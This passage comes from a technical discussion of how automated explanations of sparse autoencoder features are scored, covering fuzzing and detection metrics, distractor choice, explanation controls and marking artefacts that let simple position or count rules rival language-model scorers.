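| False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Half of windows active | 1% active | 0.1% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 90% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 99% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 99.9% | 90% | 47% |

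Cutting false positives by a factor of 100 raises precision from 0.9% to 47%, which makes the explanation far more useful for finding a rare feature, but it raises balanced accuracy by only 0.05. The usual test also has too few distractors to separate the last two rows. With 100 distractors, one mistake gives a measured false-positive rate of 1%, and a scorer that makes no mistakes could easily have a true rate of either 1% or 0.1%.

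Paulo and colleagues criticise simulation for concentrating on activating text, because telling inactive contexts from active ones seems to them relatively more important. Their classification test includes inactive text but weights errors on inactive and active windows equally, which fits poorly with their argument for classification.

Still, there are good reasons to test on equal numbers. For a feature this rare, a random sample of 200 windows would usually contain no active ones, so we couldn't use it to measure the true-positive rate. A score that doesn't depend on frequency also lets us compare common features with rare ones. And the calculation applies more directly to detection, where we could run the scorer over a large collection of text, than to fuzzing, where someone has to add the marks first. The fuzzing equivalent would be to mark each token in turn and ask the scorer about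 it. Precision at the same error rates would then be even lower, because a feature is active on a smaller share of tokens than of windows.

A score of 0.90 is therefore evidence that the explanation carries information about the feature. It doesn't mean that text matching the explanation will activate the feature 90% of the time.

For someone who cares about rare features, the left edge of the ROC curve matters most because false positives are fewest there. One can report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, as researchers who study privacy attacks often do. A forum post titled *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers* proposes comparing each positive example with several negatives at once rather than just one. In the worked example, only three of the five activating examples outrank all five distractors, so the score would be 0.60 instead of 0.88. Both approaches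 need graded confidences, and estimating performance at false-positive rates near 0.1% would require thousands of distractors per feature.

### Adjusting for how often features are active

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report F1 instead of accuracy, which they consider misleading because features are inactive far more often than they are active. However, they compute F1 on 50 activating and 50 inactive sequences, and F1 on a balanced sample doesn't correct for the imbalance in real text. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, F1 is 0.90 on a balanced sample, but it would be 0.018 on text where the feature is active in 0.1% of windows.

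They also report a "frequency-adjusted" F1, which deals with a different problem. It averages the features' scores, weighting each by how often the feature is active, but doesn't change the scores themselves. The result is the expected score for the feature behind a randomly chosen activation, rather than for a feature picked at random from the list.

The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, while one feature is active on half of all tokens and has an F1 of 0.5. The ordinary average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the one frequent feature accounts for over 80% of all activations.

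Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary sparse coders (SAEs and close relatives) with binary ones, in which a feature can only be on or off, on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. The binary coders matched or beat the ordinary ones at every layer on unweighted fuzzing scores, but were often worse when features were weighted by how frequently they were active. At one layer, some of the binary coder's features were active on more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret, while no feature of the ordinary coder was active on more than 10%.

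Weighting makes sense when the aim is to explain as much of the model's activity as possible, since an unexplained feature that is active everywhere leaves a large gap. But it makes the average depend heavily on a few features and on whether the sample of 100 per layer includes them. It also gives almost no weight to rare, specific features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

Neither average shows whether a given feature's explanation is too broad. One of Quirke and colleagues' binary features got perfect scores with an explanation about "the verb 'search' or its variants". Yet one passage that activates it, a list of book titles, also includes a "Search" on which the feature is inactive. The explanation was wrong about that word, but the test included no example that would have caught the mistake.

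### Why published scores can't be compared by value

The differences so far mostly concern scores between 0 and 1, where a higher number appears to be better. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) reports mean fuzzing scores of 0.248 for SAEs trained with a new method and 0.230 for ordinary ones. Both would seem much worse than guessing if compared with Paulo and colleagues' median of 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations.

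But Levinson uses a different test and scale. The judge reads an explanation and two examples, one real and one with its most strongly activating tokens replaced by randomly drawn ones, and has to pick the real example. The score runs from −1 for always wrong to +1 for always right, and guessing gives 0. Levinson attributes this procedure to Paulo and colleagues, although their scorer judges the marks in each example separately.

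If the score is the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, 0.248 means the judge chose correctly 62.4% of the time and 0.230 means 61.5%, a gain of about 0.9 percentage points. Levinson describes the improvement as 7.6%, which is right relative to 0.230. With 20,456 matched pairs of features, the difference is statistically clear but small, and the new method's feature had the higher score in only 51.6% of pairs.

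Choosing between a real and a false example is close to the pairwise comparison that defines AUROC, so 0.62 is the more natural number to compare with other papers' scores. The comparison would still be weak, because Levinson's false examples contain altered text, while the usual ones contain unaltered text with marks in the wrong place, and the two may differ a lot in difficulty.

| Source | Reported fuzzing score | Scorer's answer | Score from guessing |
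|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | accuracy, equal numbers | yes or no | 0.5 |
| Neuronpedia | balanced accuracy | yes or no | 0.5 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | AUC | yes or no | 0.5 |
| Heap and colleagues | AUROC | not specified | 0.5 |
| Quirke and colleagues | F1, equal numbers | yes or no | about 0.5, but 0.67 for always "yes" |
| Levinson | score from −1 to +1 | choice between two examples | 0 |

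The formulas in the first three rows are interchangeable, so differences between those papers' scores come from the features, explanations, examples and scorers. Converting an F1 score to balanced accuracy also requires $t$ or $f$. For example, an F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.80 if $t=0.8$, but 0.75 if the scorer accepts every activating example ($t=1$).

Publishing the four counts for each feature would remove most of this ambiguity. According to EleutherAI's documentation, delphi's default run logs F1 scores and confusion matrices (tables of these counts) as summary metrics for each scoring method. With counts for each feature, readers could calculate its accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, and see whether the scorer's errors were mostly missed activations or false alarms. Calculating an AUROC that measures ranking would also require the scorer's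 confidence on every example.

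## Choosing the distractors

A fuzzing score measures how well the scorer separates activating examples from the distractors in that test, so it provides no information about text unlike those distractors. Distractors are usually chosen at random, which leaves out most of the cases that would expose a vague explanation.

### What random text leaves out

The explanation "the word stop" is too broad for the earlier feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A distractor can expose this mistake only if it has a marked "stop" in some other context. If one token in 10,000 is "stop", a hundred random windows of 32 tokens contain the word 0.32 times on average. With two marked tokens per window, a marked "stop" appears on average once in every fifty tests. The scorer can therefore accept every activating example and reject practically every distractor, which gives a bad explanation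 a near-perfect score.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limit of random distractors. It should get worse as SAEs grow, because their features become sparser and more specific.

Adding a few hard cases to the test doesn't help much. If a share $h$ of the distractors contain "stop" in the wrong context, and the scorer accepts all of these but makes no other mistakes, its balanced accuracy is

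$$1-\frac{h}{2}$$

One hard case among 100 distractors lowers the score to 0.995, while using only hard cases lowers it to 0.5. The score therefore depends heavily on the mix of distractors, and reporting the false-positive rate for each kind separately is more informative.

Some features are active on a word wherever it occurs, so "the word stop" would be the right explanation for one of them. To find such features in GPT-2, EleutherAI first selected those with at most twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. The team then put each of these tokens into two nonsense sequences, along with 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and measured how often the feature was still active. In a sample of 1,000 features from alternate layers, a substantial share of those in the early layers didn't depend on context. Running this check first would show whether an explanation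 needs to mention context.

### Three harder kinds

Distractors are harder when they mark the same token in a context where the feature is inactive, mark the wrong tokens in an activating window, or come from a window where a similar feature is active. Each kind exposes different mistakes. The table compares two explanations of the earlier invented feature for "bank" (a river's edge), one that names only the word and one that names only the topic.

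| Distractor | Scorer given "the word 'bank'" | Scorer given "text about rivers" |
|---|---|---|
| Random window: `The committee <<approved>> the budget.` | rejects it | rejects it |
| Same token, other context: `He paid the cheque in at the <<bank>>.` | wrongly accepts it | rejects it |
| Wrong token, activating window: `She sat on the bank and watched the <<boats>>.` | rejects it | may wrongly accept it |
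| Similar feature active: `The <<current>> carried the raft downstream.` | rejects it | probably accepts it wrongly |

Both explanations are poor, but the random window doesn't lower either one's score. Marking the wrong tokens in activating windows often makes the task harder for the scorer, but it wouldn't expose the explanation that names only the word, because the scorer just has to notice that the mark isn't on "bank". Exposing that explanation requires a distractor with "bank" in a financial context.

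Windows where the word occurs but the feature is inactive are often easy to find, because the pipeline has already saved the feature's activations over millions of tokens. One example is the "Search" in a list of book titles, which Quirke and colleagues' test missed. EleutherAI also suggested making counterexamples from activating text, either by replacing the active token with a synonym on which the feature is inactive or by having a language model rewrite the relevant context around the token.

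Finding windows where a similar feature is active takes one more step. The cosine similarity between two features' directions in the SAE measures how closely they align:

$$\cos(f_i,f_j)=\frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_j\rVert}$$

Features in a large SAE have many close neighbours because of feature splitting, in which one feature of a smaller SAE becomes several narrower ones. An explanation that fits all of these equally well doesn't identify any one of them.

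### How far scores fall

In 2024, EleutherAI tested a variant of detection in which the distractors were the top ten activating examples from the tested feature's ten nearest neighbours. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, then rose again as the team took distractors from more distant neighbours.

The explanations may not be as bad as that suggests. Similar features are often active on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove the neighbours' examples that also activated the tested feature, so a scorer would have lost credit for correctly accepting them. But this can explain the whole fall only if nearly all the neighbours' examples activated the tested feature. If half did, and the rest were as easy to reject as random text, a score of 0.80 would have fallen to 0.65 rather than 0.50.

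A later paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), avoids this problem by using harder distractors, which are windows where the tested feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. Each explanation was tested on up to 50 activating windows, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 of the harder distractors. One language model wrote the explanations and another judged whether the feature would be active, and then the two models swapped roles. The scores are AUROCs based on the judge's relative confidence in "yes" and "no", so they measure how well the judge ranks active windows above inactive ones. The table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen features of an ordinary SAE for each model.

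| Model containing the features | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: harder | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
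| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Every score fell by 0.04 to 0.16 but stayed well above 0.5. The explanations therefore carry some information that separates a feature from its neighbours, though much less than the random test suggests. When Qwen explained Gemma-2-9B's features, the score lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

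The ranking of the models also changed. When Qwen wrote the explanations, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.08 higher than GPT-2 on random distractors but was level with it on the harder ones. This may be because the larger model's features are easier to tell from random text but no easier to tell from each other.

The choice of distractors can also change which SAE design looks better. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained after removing the direction that accounts for most of the variance in a model's activations. For the 100 features whose removal most damaged GPT-2's predictions, with Mistral as the explainer, the new design scored 0.715 and the ordinary one 0.665 on random distractors, but on harder distractors the new design scored 0.619 and the ordinary one 0.629. With Qwen as the explainer, the new design led by more than 0.2 on both kinds. In Llama-3.1-8B the ordinary SAE scored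 higher, and with Mistral as the explainer its lead grew from 0.10 on random distractors to 0.20 on harder ones. We therefore can't correct a published score for easy distractors by subtracting a fixed amount.

These are all detection scores, as are EleutherAI's. In a fuzzing version, the marks would presumably go on the tokens where the neighbouring feature is active, which would show the scorer which word to judge. Scores could fall by more or less than they do in detection.

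### Using disagreement between scores

Comparing several scores for the same explanation can reveal some of the faults that harder distractors would reveal. Paulo and colleagues calculated five scores for each of 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 100 activating and 100 inactive windows per feature. The table shows the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

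| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Detection scores are closer to embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on recognising the right kind of passage, than to simulation scores. Part of the disagreement between fuzzing and simulation comes from the model used as the scorer. On a subset of 100 features, the correlation between the two rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the simulation instead of Llama 70B.

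Fuzzing and detection scores may agree partly because both use the same kind of distractor. In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, which put the wrong marks in activating windows, the two scores were uncorrelated for explanations written from randomly sampled examples. The two studies also used different SAEs and language models, so the distractors are only one possible cause of the difference.

Random distractors can leave a scorer's likely mistakes almost untested, as with the linking-verb feature, which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The fuzzing scorer could have made mistakes on a marked "is" where the feature was inactive, but randomly placed marks seldom land on that word. Even if one token in a hundred were "is", 100 distractors with two marks each would include only about two marked "is" tokens.

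In detection, any linking verb in an inactive window can cause a false positive. The scorer wrongly accepted a sentence ending "down the road is better in the long run", and rejected sentences that did activate the feature, such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". The score of 0.43 is slightly below chance, by about two standard errors for a test of this size. The explanation gives the scorer almost no help in telling which contexts activate the feature. Fuzzing with same-token distractors would also expose this fault.

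The web-address feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, and it needs a different kind of distractor. If the distractors had marked the wrong part of an activating address, the fuzzing scorer would have had to choose between the parts, as the simulator had to.

Two other features that Paulo and colleagues describe show how a low score can come from the scoring method. One is active on "plus" in phrases like "plus installation and construction costs", and its explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions. Its simulation score was 0.73 because the simulator could match this explanation to the right word, but its embedding score was only 0.43 because a sentence about building costs isn't close in meaning to a description of conjunctions. The other feature's explanation is about direction, movement and progression. Its embedding score was 0.74, since most activating passages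 mention motion, but its simulation score was 0.04 because the simulator picked the wrong verbs and prepositions.

Agreement between fuzzing and detection scores is weaker evidence than disagreement. With random distractors, the explanation "the word stop" would score well on both tests, because nearly all the distractors in either test lack the word.

Two scoring methods can agree on averages over whole SAEs even when they disagree on single features. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) tested a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features so that the first 16,000 or so can rebuild the activations on their own, as can the first 32,000. It scored lower than an ordinary SAE on both simulation and fuzzing, though only slightly on fuzzing. Features near the start of the list scored higher on both tests. In simulation, the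 mean correlation was 0.74 for the innermost set and 0.57 for the outermost. The two scores use different scales, so the smaller gap in fuzzing doesn't necessarily mean that the designs are closer on that test.

### Whether the feature is active on new text

Every activating example in a fuzzing test is a passage where the feature was active, so the test measures how often the scorer recognises the feature's activations, but not how often similar text would activate the feature. If a feature were active on a random half of all mentions of watermelons, the explanation "mentions of watermelons" would still fit every activating example and hardly any random distractors.

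*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this missing quantity directly. The team collects 15 short passages that activate a feature, has GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and runs the new passages through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share that activate it. The prompt contains no explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation can't lower the result. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

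They compared sensitivity with SAEBench's interpretability score, which is closer to detection than to fuzzing, on 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE. The correlation was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the text written to resemble their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

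Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so the team ran a blinded check with human annotators. The annotators rated 79% of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real activating passages, so poor imitation probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. These figures cover only features that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and stayed active on at least 90% of their shortened passages. This filter removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the larger ones, whose remaining features were probably the simpler ones.

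Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. When an SAE has both a "math" feature and a narrower "algebra" feature, training for sparsity can leave the "math" feature inactive on algebra because the narrower one covers it. An algebra passage would then count as a harder distractor for the "math" feature, and a scorer told that the feature represents mathematics would reasonably accept it. The resulting low score would reflect an irregular feature more than a careless explanation. A more accurate label, such as "mathematics except algebra", might raise the score but would also show that the feature isn't a general detector of mathematics.

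Sensitivity also depends on what counts as similar text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a feature that is strongly active on worked explanations, such as one about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. It is also strongly active on a sentence about a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, but inactive on some paraphrases of its top examples. The paper concludes that the feature responds to certain technical and geometric words rather than to reasoning. If the feature were labeled "reasoning", its inactivity on the paraphrases would look like poor sensitivity, but we would expect a feature that responds to particular words to be inactive when those words change.

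## Checking that the scorer uses the explanation

The simplest check on a fuzzing score is to give the scorer an explanation of a different feature. If the scorer does just as well with the wrong explanation, its score with the right one isn't evidence for that explanation. When Paulo and colleagues ran this control, the median fuzzing score was 0.51. The median detection score was also 0.51, down from 0.74 with the right explanations.

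With random explanations, the middle half of fuzzing scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.57. Guessing on 100 activating examples and 100 distractors would give a middle half of about 0.48 to 0.52, so some wrong explanations probably raise the score and others lower it. An explanation about past-tense verbs will partly fit a feature for verbs of motion, while one about common function words may fit the randomly marked distractors better than the real activations. Since a quarter of the wrong explanations scored above 0.57, a score of 0.57 for a single feature is weak evidence for its explanation. Scoring several wrong explanations for each feature gives a better baseline than assuming 0.5. EleutherAI's *delphi* (2024) includes a loader for random explanations, so this control needs little more than extra scoring runs.

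### What a wrong explanation can't test

A drop to 0.51 shows that this scorer needs the explanation, but the examples might still contain other clues that would let a different scorer find the right answers without it.

A scorer could pass the control while ignoring the details of the explanation. It could answer "no" to every example when the explanation is unrelated to the passages, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and otherwise accept the examples with the fewest marks. If distractors usually have more marks than activating examples, this scorer would do very well with any vaguely relevant explanation.

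Chen found something similar with a real model, a small text encoder trained to predict which tokens in a passage activate a feature, given an explanation of that feature. On 100 new features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. The same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so most of the score was available from the passages alone. Replacing the explanations hid this. The first model kept only 31% of its score when given another feature's explanation and 12% when given a blank one, which made the score seem to depend mainly on the explanation. It fell that far because the model had learned to use explanations and did badly when they were wrong or missing.

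The wrong-explanation control therefore needs a second comparison, with the best score possible without the explanation. For this, Chen uses explanation-free rules, which also ignore the text and use only facts about how an example was built, such as the positions of its marks. Researchers have used similar baselines to find flaws in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where models could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences.

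### How the marks give away the answer

Chen's main data are fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia for an SAE on GPT-2 small. The sample covers 500 randomly chosen features and 1,001 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored one run, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each scored half of the rest. A typical feature has 20 activating examples and 5 distractors, far fewer than the 100 of each in Neuronpedia's description of the test. With five distractors, each one the scorer wrongly accepts lowers balanced accuracy by 0.1.

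The scorer could use the position of the marks as a clue instead of the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its activating examples to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, and in 91.3% of them this peak is on the ninth token, the centre. The code marks every token with at least 30% of the example's maximum activation, which always includes the peak. For distractors, the code chooses which tokens to mark at random, but it resets the random number generator to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore fall on the same positions in every distractor and almost never include the centre.

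The number of marks is another clue, because distractors average 3.6 marks while activating examples average 1.9. Each distractor gets as many marks as the activating examples have active tokens on average, rounded up, but the activating examples are marked only on tokens above the 30% threshold. EleutherAI originally described using the average number of *marked* tokens, which would have avoided most of this difference.

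Matching the average number of marks wouldn't completely remove the clue, though. Suppose activating examples have one, two or three marks equally often, while distractors always have two. A rule that accepts every example except those with two marks would accept two-thirds of the activating examples and no distractors, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

In this invented set of examples, the centre rule accepts an example if its ninth token is marked, and the count rule accepts it if it has a different number of marks from the distractors.

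| Example | Marked positions | Centre rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating | 9 | yes | yes |
| Activating | 9, 10 | yes | yes |
| Activating, peak off centre | 6 | no | yes |
| Distractor | 2, 5, 12, 16 | no | no |
| Another distractor | 2, 5, 12, 16 | no | no |

On the stored runs, balanced accuracy was 0.979 for the centre rule, 0.969 for the count rule, and 0.838 on average for the language models. The centre rule scored higher than Gemini in 312 runs and lower in 59, and higher than Llama in 437 and lower in 23. A score of 0.84 on these examples is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is informative.

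The centre rule's score is uncertain because Neuronpedia stored the text, the activations and the scorer's verdicts but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the runs used a different starting value for the random generator, the distractors' marks would have been in different places. If 3.6 marks were placed at random among 17 tokens, they would include the centre about 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which isn't a statistically significant lead.

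The count rule's 0.969 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the starting value. The stored activations determine how many marks each example had, wherever the distractors' marks fell. The result still depends on the threshold and the counting method having been the same during the runs.

Using graded confidences instead of yes-or-no answers narrows the gap between the scorer and the rules. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. On the first 50 features in the SAE, Jev's balanced accuracy on fuzzing was 0.797, but its AUROC (the fuzz ROC) was 0.949, so it ranked the examples much better than its yes-or-no answers suggest. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. On these features, it was 0.985 for the centre rule and 0.956 for the count rule, so Jev's fuzz ROC was still slightly below the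 score from counting marks.

### How the clues differ between pipelines

Moving the peak away from the centre removes the position clue but still leaves the number of marks as a clue. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows, and the peak can fall anywhere in them. On the 12 features with stored runs, the centre rule scored only 0.552, but the count rule scored 0.981 because distractors averaged 19.9 marks and activating examples averaged 9.2.

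In the current version of delphi, the clue is almost the reverse of Neuronpedia's. Delphi's windows are 32 tokens long, and it always marks the 25th token of a distractor and at least one other. By default, the peak of an activating example can be anywhere in the window, so only 4.3% of activating examples have a mark on the 25th token. A rule that rejects any example with a mark on that token would reject every distractor and accept 95.7% of activating examples, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

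This may have started as an attempt to prevent the problem. Delphi has a setting called `center_examples` that is supposed to put every peak at the 25th token. With the peaks there, marking the 25th token of every distractor would make the two kinds of example look alike. But Chen found that a code change had reversed the setting, so turning it on leaves the windows uncentred. Turning it off centres them, and the rule for the 25th token then scores 0.491. But the extra marks still reveal the answer, because a rule based on the last token scores 0.994.

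| Examples | Position rule | Count rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |
| delphi, centred windows | 0.994 | 0.935 | not run |

Chen chose the last-token rule after looking at the data, so its 0.994 is probably too high. Chen generated the delphi examples for 50 features with delphi's own code rather than taking them from a published study, so the table doesn't show how any published delphi score compares with these rules.

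The same Delphi code also failed to keep the explainer's examples separate from the scorer's. It drew both with the same random seed, and 10 of the 50 activating test examples for every feature had also been shown to the explainer. If the scorer accepted all 10 of these and 80% of the rest, its true-positive rate would be 0.84 instead of 0.80, which would raise balanced accuracy by 0.02. A wrong-explanation control wouldn't reveal the overlap, because another feature's explanation doesn't benefit from it.

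Other designs could have similar clues. In Kurochkin and colleagues' design, the centre token of an activating window is always active. Half the distractors are activating windows with the wrong tokens marked, so their marks never fall on the centre. Chen didn't test this pipeline, but a centre rule should do well on it. SAEBench also centres its windows, but its detection test doesn't mark tokens, so neither rule would work there.

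### The most a rule can score from the marks

The difference between the marks on activating examples and those on distractors limits how well any rule based on them can do. Let $s$ be what the rule uses, such as the number of marks or whether the centre has one. Let $P_+(s)$ be the share of activating examples with the value $s$, and $P_-(s)$ the share of distractors. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

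$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_s\left|P_+(s)-P_-(s)\right|$$

It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If the rule answers "yes" with probability $g(s)$, the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates is

$$t-f=\sum_s g(s)\left[P_+(s)-P_-(s)\right]$$

This is largest when the rule always answers "yes" where the bracket is positive and always "no" elsewhere. Since both distributions add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones must add up to half of the total absolute difference. That is the total variation distance, so $t-f$ can't exceed it, and

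$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

Suppose the centre token has a mark in 95% of activating examples and 5% of distractors. The distance is then

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac12\left(|0.95-0.05|+|0.05-0.95|\right)=0.9$$

and the limit is 0.95. Answering "yes" whenever the centre has a mark reaches it exactly, since $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$. If the centre had a mark equally often in both kinds of example, the distance would be 0, and no rule based on the centre could do better than 0.5.

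For an AUROC, the limit is slightly higher. Every point on the ROC curve must satisfy $t\le f+\mathrm{TV}$, and the area under that boundary is

$$1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.9, this limit is 0.995. A rule that only checks the centre still can't exceed 0.95, because it sorts the examples into two groups, but one that uses graded information, such as the number of marks, could get closer to 0.995.

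These limits apply only to rules that ignore the text and the explanation. A scorer that uses both could classify every example correctly even if the marks carry no information. The limits also depend on which facts about the marks we consider, since the full pattern of marks can distinguish examples that look the same at the centre.

In a small test, using the full pattern can be misleading. If every example has a different pattern, a table of the right answer for each pattern would score 1 without finding anything that applies to new examples. The rules should therefore be simple and chosen in advance, or tested on new examples.

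### Whether the language models use the clues

A language model's score may not come from these clues, even though a rule could use them. The scorer gets no feedback on its answers, so it has no obvious way to learn that marks in the centre are correct.

Chen looked for examples on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, since a scorer that followed the rule would make the same mistakes. There were only 16 for each of three language models. Eleven were activating examples with no mark on the centre, which the rule would reject. Two models accepted 9 of these and the third accepted 10. The other five were distractors with a mark on the centre, and all three models rejected all of them. This suggests the models weren't following the centre rule, but with so few examples, a weaker influence from the rule could easily go unnoticed.

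The evidence on the number of marks is more ambiguous. Features on which the count rule was more accurate also tended to get higher scores from the language models, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The number of marks may have influenced the models. Alternatively, some features may be active on a few clear-cut tokens, which would make them easier both for the count rule and for a model that uses the explanation.

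Extra marks could also make the test easier for a scorer that follows its instructions. The prompt requires every marked token to fit the explanation, so each wrong mark gives the scorer another chance to reject a distractor. If a randomly chosen token has a 30% chance of seeming to fit, and the tokens are independent, a distractor with two marks passes 9% of the time and one with four marks passes less than 1% of the time. A vague explanation would therefore get a better score because the distractors have more marks. The wrong-explanation control wouldn't detect this either, because the scorer is using the explanation.

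### Whether the clues change the ranking of features

If the clues raised every feature's score by the same amount, one could still compare features by score. Chen tested this with simulation rather than fuzzing. Simulation has the same problem with centred windows, since predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for every other token gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations on the 500 GPT-2 features.

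Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages with its scores on new passages in which the peak could be anywhere. Before the analysis, Chen wrote down that harm would require the scores on the stored passages to follow the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's scores on the new passages, by a statistically clear margin.

Instead, the stored scores matched the scores on the new passages more closely (rank correlation 0.73) than the centre rule's scores (0.51). The position of the peak seemed to affect the scores, but the test didn't show that it changed the ranking.

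This is only mildly reassuring. When Chen tried the test on artificial scores that mixed the centre rule's scores with the scores on the new passages, it didn't detect harm until the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, so it could miss a substantial effect on the ranking. The test also used a single scorer and a single SAE, and it isn't direct evidence about fuzzing, where the number of marks matters too.

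Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 features. Some of this drop may have occurred because the new passages were longer and a larger share of them were inactive.

Chen also checked whether the clues affect which of several explanations scores highest for a feature. The top-scoring explanation differed between the two sets of passages for 13 of the 49 features. But it differed almost as often between two random halves of the same set, so the test was too noisy to show whether the clues had any effect.

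There is no good evidence that the clues have led researchers to misrank features within one pipeline. Comparisons between pipelines are riskier because the clues differ in form and strength. The clues may also matter when comparing SAEs within a pipeline, if one SAE's features are active on more tokens and so produce distractors with more marks, but Chen didn't test this.

### Building examples without the clues

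Cutting windows so that the peak is equally likely to fall anywhere removes the position clue. Chen did this for the 49 features, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text. Predicting activity on the centre token then gave a correlation of 0.003, and the best single position, chosen afterwards, gave 0.015. Shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both were clearly using the explanation.

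The clue is easy to reintroduce by accident. In an earlier attempt, Chen joined four stored passages together, hoping that the peaks would no longer be in a predictable place, but they were at the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those four points scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

New windows also require new activations, and for GPT-2 these depend heavily on whether the input includes the special token that opens a sequence. When Chen recomputed the activations without that token, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was 0.082. Including it raised the correlation to 0.978. If the token is missing, the first ordinary word takes its place and gets an abnormally large activation vector, which can dominate the SAE's output.

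Marking random positions isn't enough for fuzzing, because the number of marks can still differ between activating examples and distractors, as the Gemma runs show. Chen proposes copying the marks for each distractor from a randomly chosen activating example of the same feature and the same length. If the activating example has marks on tokens 4 and 5, the distractor gets marks on its own tokens 4 and 5. The marks then have the same distribution in both groups, so the total variation distance is 0 and no rule based only on the marks can be expected to score above 0.5. Chen derived this result but didn't build or score any such examples, so we don't know how far language models' fuzzing scores would fall.

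Copied marks would be harder to use in distractors made from activating windows, because the copied positions might include a token on which the feature is active, and discarding those cases would make the distributions differ again. Copying would also leave clues in the text. If the marks in activating examples always fall on numbers and those in distractors fall on unrelated words, a language model might guess which marks belong together without being told what the feature is. Asking the scorer to judge the same examples without an explanation could check for this.

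Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule's score beside the scorer's, on the same examples. By this standard, a score is evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the rule's and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanation is shuffled. The language models' score of 0.838 on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 features doesn't meet the first condition. This doesn't mean the explanations are bad. The models may well have used them, but their score on these examples doesn't establish that they did.

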